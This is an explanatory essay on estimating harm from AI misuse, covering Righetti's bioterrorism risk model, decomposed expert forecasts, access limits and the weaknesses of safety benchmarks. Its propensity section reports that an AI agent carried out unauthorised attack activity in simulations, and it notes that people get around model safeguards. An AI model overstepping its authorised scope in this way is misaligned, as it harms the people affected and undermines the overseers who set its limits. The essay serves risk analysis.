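### From trained graduates to expected deaths

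Estimates for biology cannot draw on a steady record of attacks. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Righetti (2025) starts from a hypothetical trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. Righetti asks how much this would increase the danger from individuals or very small groups who want to start an epidemic, if nobody added safeguards.

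The calculation needs many assumptions that no trial of graduates could supply. These are the central values for three groups of people:

| | Biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
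| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti also allows for some people being caught or stopped, and assumes that about 20% of attacks would cause an epidemic. Such an epidemic might kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

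Most of the added risk comes from the graduates. Without AI, 200,000 of them could make the virus and 0.03 per million of those would try each year, which gives 0.006 attempts a year. With AI, 2.2 million could make it and 0.06 per million would try, which gives about 0.13 attempts a year, or 22 times as many. The imaginary trial measures only the increase in ability, which accounts for a factor of 11. The other factor of two comes from the assumption that AI makes able people twice as likely to try. Without that assumption, the risk from graduates would be half as large.

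Righetti concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The central estimate of expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion in damage. The 14,000 figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, with about 10,000 expected deaths.

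The reviewers could see the author's model, which may have pulled their estimates towards his. The premise is also still hypothetical, since the trial by Hong and colleagues found no increase in the share of novices who completed all the core laboratory tasks. The report is mainly useful for showing what such an increase would mean if a later trial found one, and which other assumptions would then matter most.

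### Whether to break the estimate into parts

Experts could skip the multiplication and estimate the yearly damage directly, using everything they know about a model rather than one or two benchmark scores. They could also account for effects that SaferAI's models miss because they treat the factors as independent. For example, a profitable kind of attack attracts more criminals, and heavy losses lead companies to spend more on defence.

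SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. When the question is broad, each expert may picture a different attack, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what the question means. Separate estimates for each stage of an attack also show defenders which stage most needs attention. The researchers concede that they don't know whether better answers to the narrow questions produce a better total when multiplied together, and they haven't yet compared the two approaches.

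Their reply is more convincing about explaining an estimate than about its accuracy. If experts agreed on every factor but disagreed about the total, some of them would have to reject the formula, and a total calculated only from the factors would hide that disagreement. The researchers would like to collect both kinds of estimate in future. A large difference between them would at least show that the formula or the experts had missed something.

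A deeper doubt is whether probabilities like these mean much. If the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15%, the chance of 20 years without one is 97%, and if the yearly chance is 1.0%, it is still 82%. Twenty years without such an epidemic would therefore barely help to decide between Righetti's two figures, even though one is almost seven times the other. Righetti himself points out that two researchers used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

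The doubt is weaker for cybercrime because it causes losses every year. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and no such increase followed, people could look for the mistake. A qualitative prediction of "significant" harm is much harder to refute. Incomplete records would make the check difficult, but experience can improve cyber estimates in a way that it probably can't for estimates of epidemics started by lone attackers.

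Even an unreliable estimate of total harm can make an argument clearer, because it gives critics something specific to correct, which calling the risk "serious" does not. For example, anyone who thinks that AI wouldn't make graduates more willing to attack can change that one assumption in Righetti's model and see how the estimate changes. The danger is that people will quote 12,000 deaths or $100 billion without the range or the assumptions.

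### Access, safeguards and intent

SaferAI's estimates assume that attackers can use everything a model can do. Murray and colleagues considered adding a factor for access but left it out because people can still get around the safeguards of leading models. The assumption may be fair for determined attackers, but it makes a large difference to the estimated loss. In the invented example, AI raised the yearly loss from $10 million to $60 million. If only a fifth of the attackers could use the model and the rest carried on as before, the loss would be $20 million.

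A developer can restrict access, as OpenAI did with the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra after rating the model Critical. But AISI warns that access to capabilities now under control may spread over time.

Capability tests don't measure how many people want to cause harm. Righetti assumes that fewer than one in a million people who are able to cause it would try in a given year. Doubling that rate increases the risk as much as doubling the number of able people. Researchers can measure ability in a trial, but they have only a few historical cases from which to estimate intent.

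### The system's own propensity

An AI agent can also cause harm that no user intended. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding concerns propensity. The invented example doesn't include this route to harm, since every attack in it begins with a person who wants one.

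OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and keeping to its authorised scope. They also found it significantly less likely to do potentially destructive things in realistic browsing and office settings, such as losing data or making unauthorised payments. Both sets of results can be correct, because propensity depends on the situation. A model may behave well during office work and still overstep its instructions during a simulated attack. A developer who describes a model's propensity with one figure therefore needs to say which situations the figure covers.

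Many safety benchmarks report a single rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they divided the levels of severity. About a third of the 210 stated which risks they did not cover.

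A failure rate on a benchmark is not the probability of a failure in use, because the benchmark's designers choose how often each kind of request appears. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are among real users. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. In a large collection of real conversations, hateful or toxic requests were almost three times as common as requests about self-harm. The estimated number of failures per 100,000 real requests is therefore about 1 for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxic language, a wider gap than in the benchmark failure rates.

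The adjustment assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as those in the benchmark, which may be wrong if some users try to get around the safeguards. It also leaves out severity. One answer that encourages a suicidal person could do more harm than many insults, so the kind of request with the lower rate could still be more dangerous.
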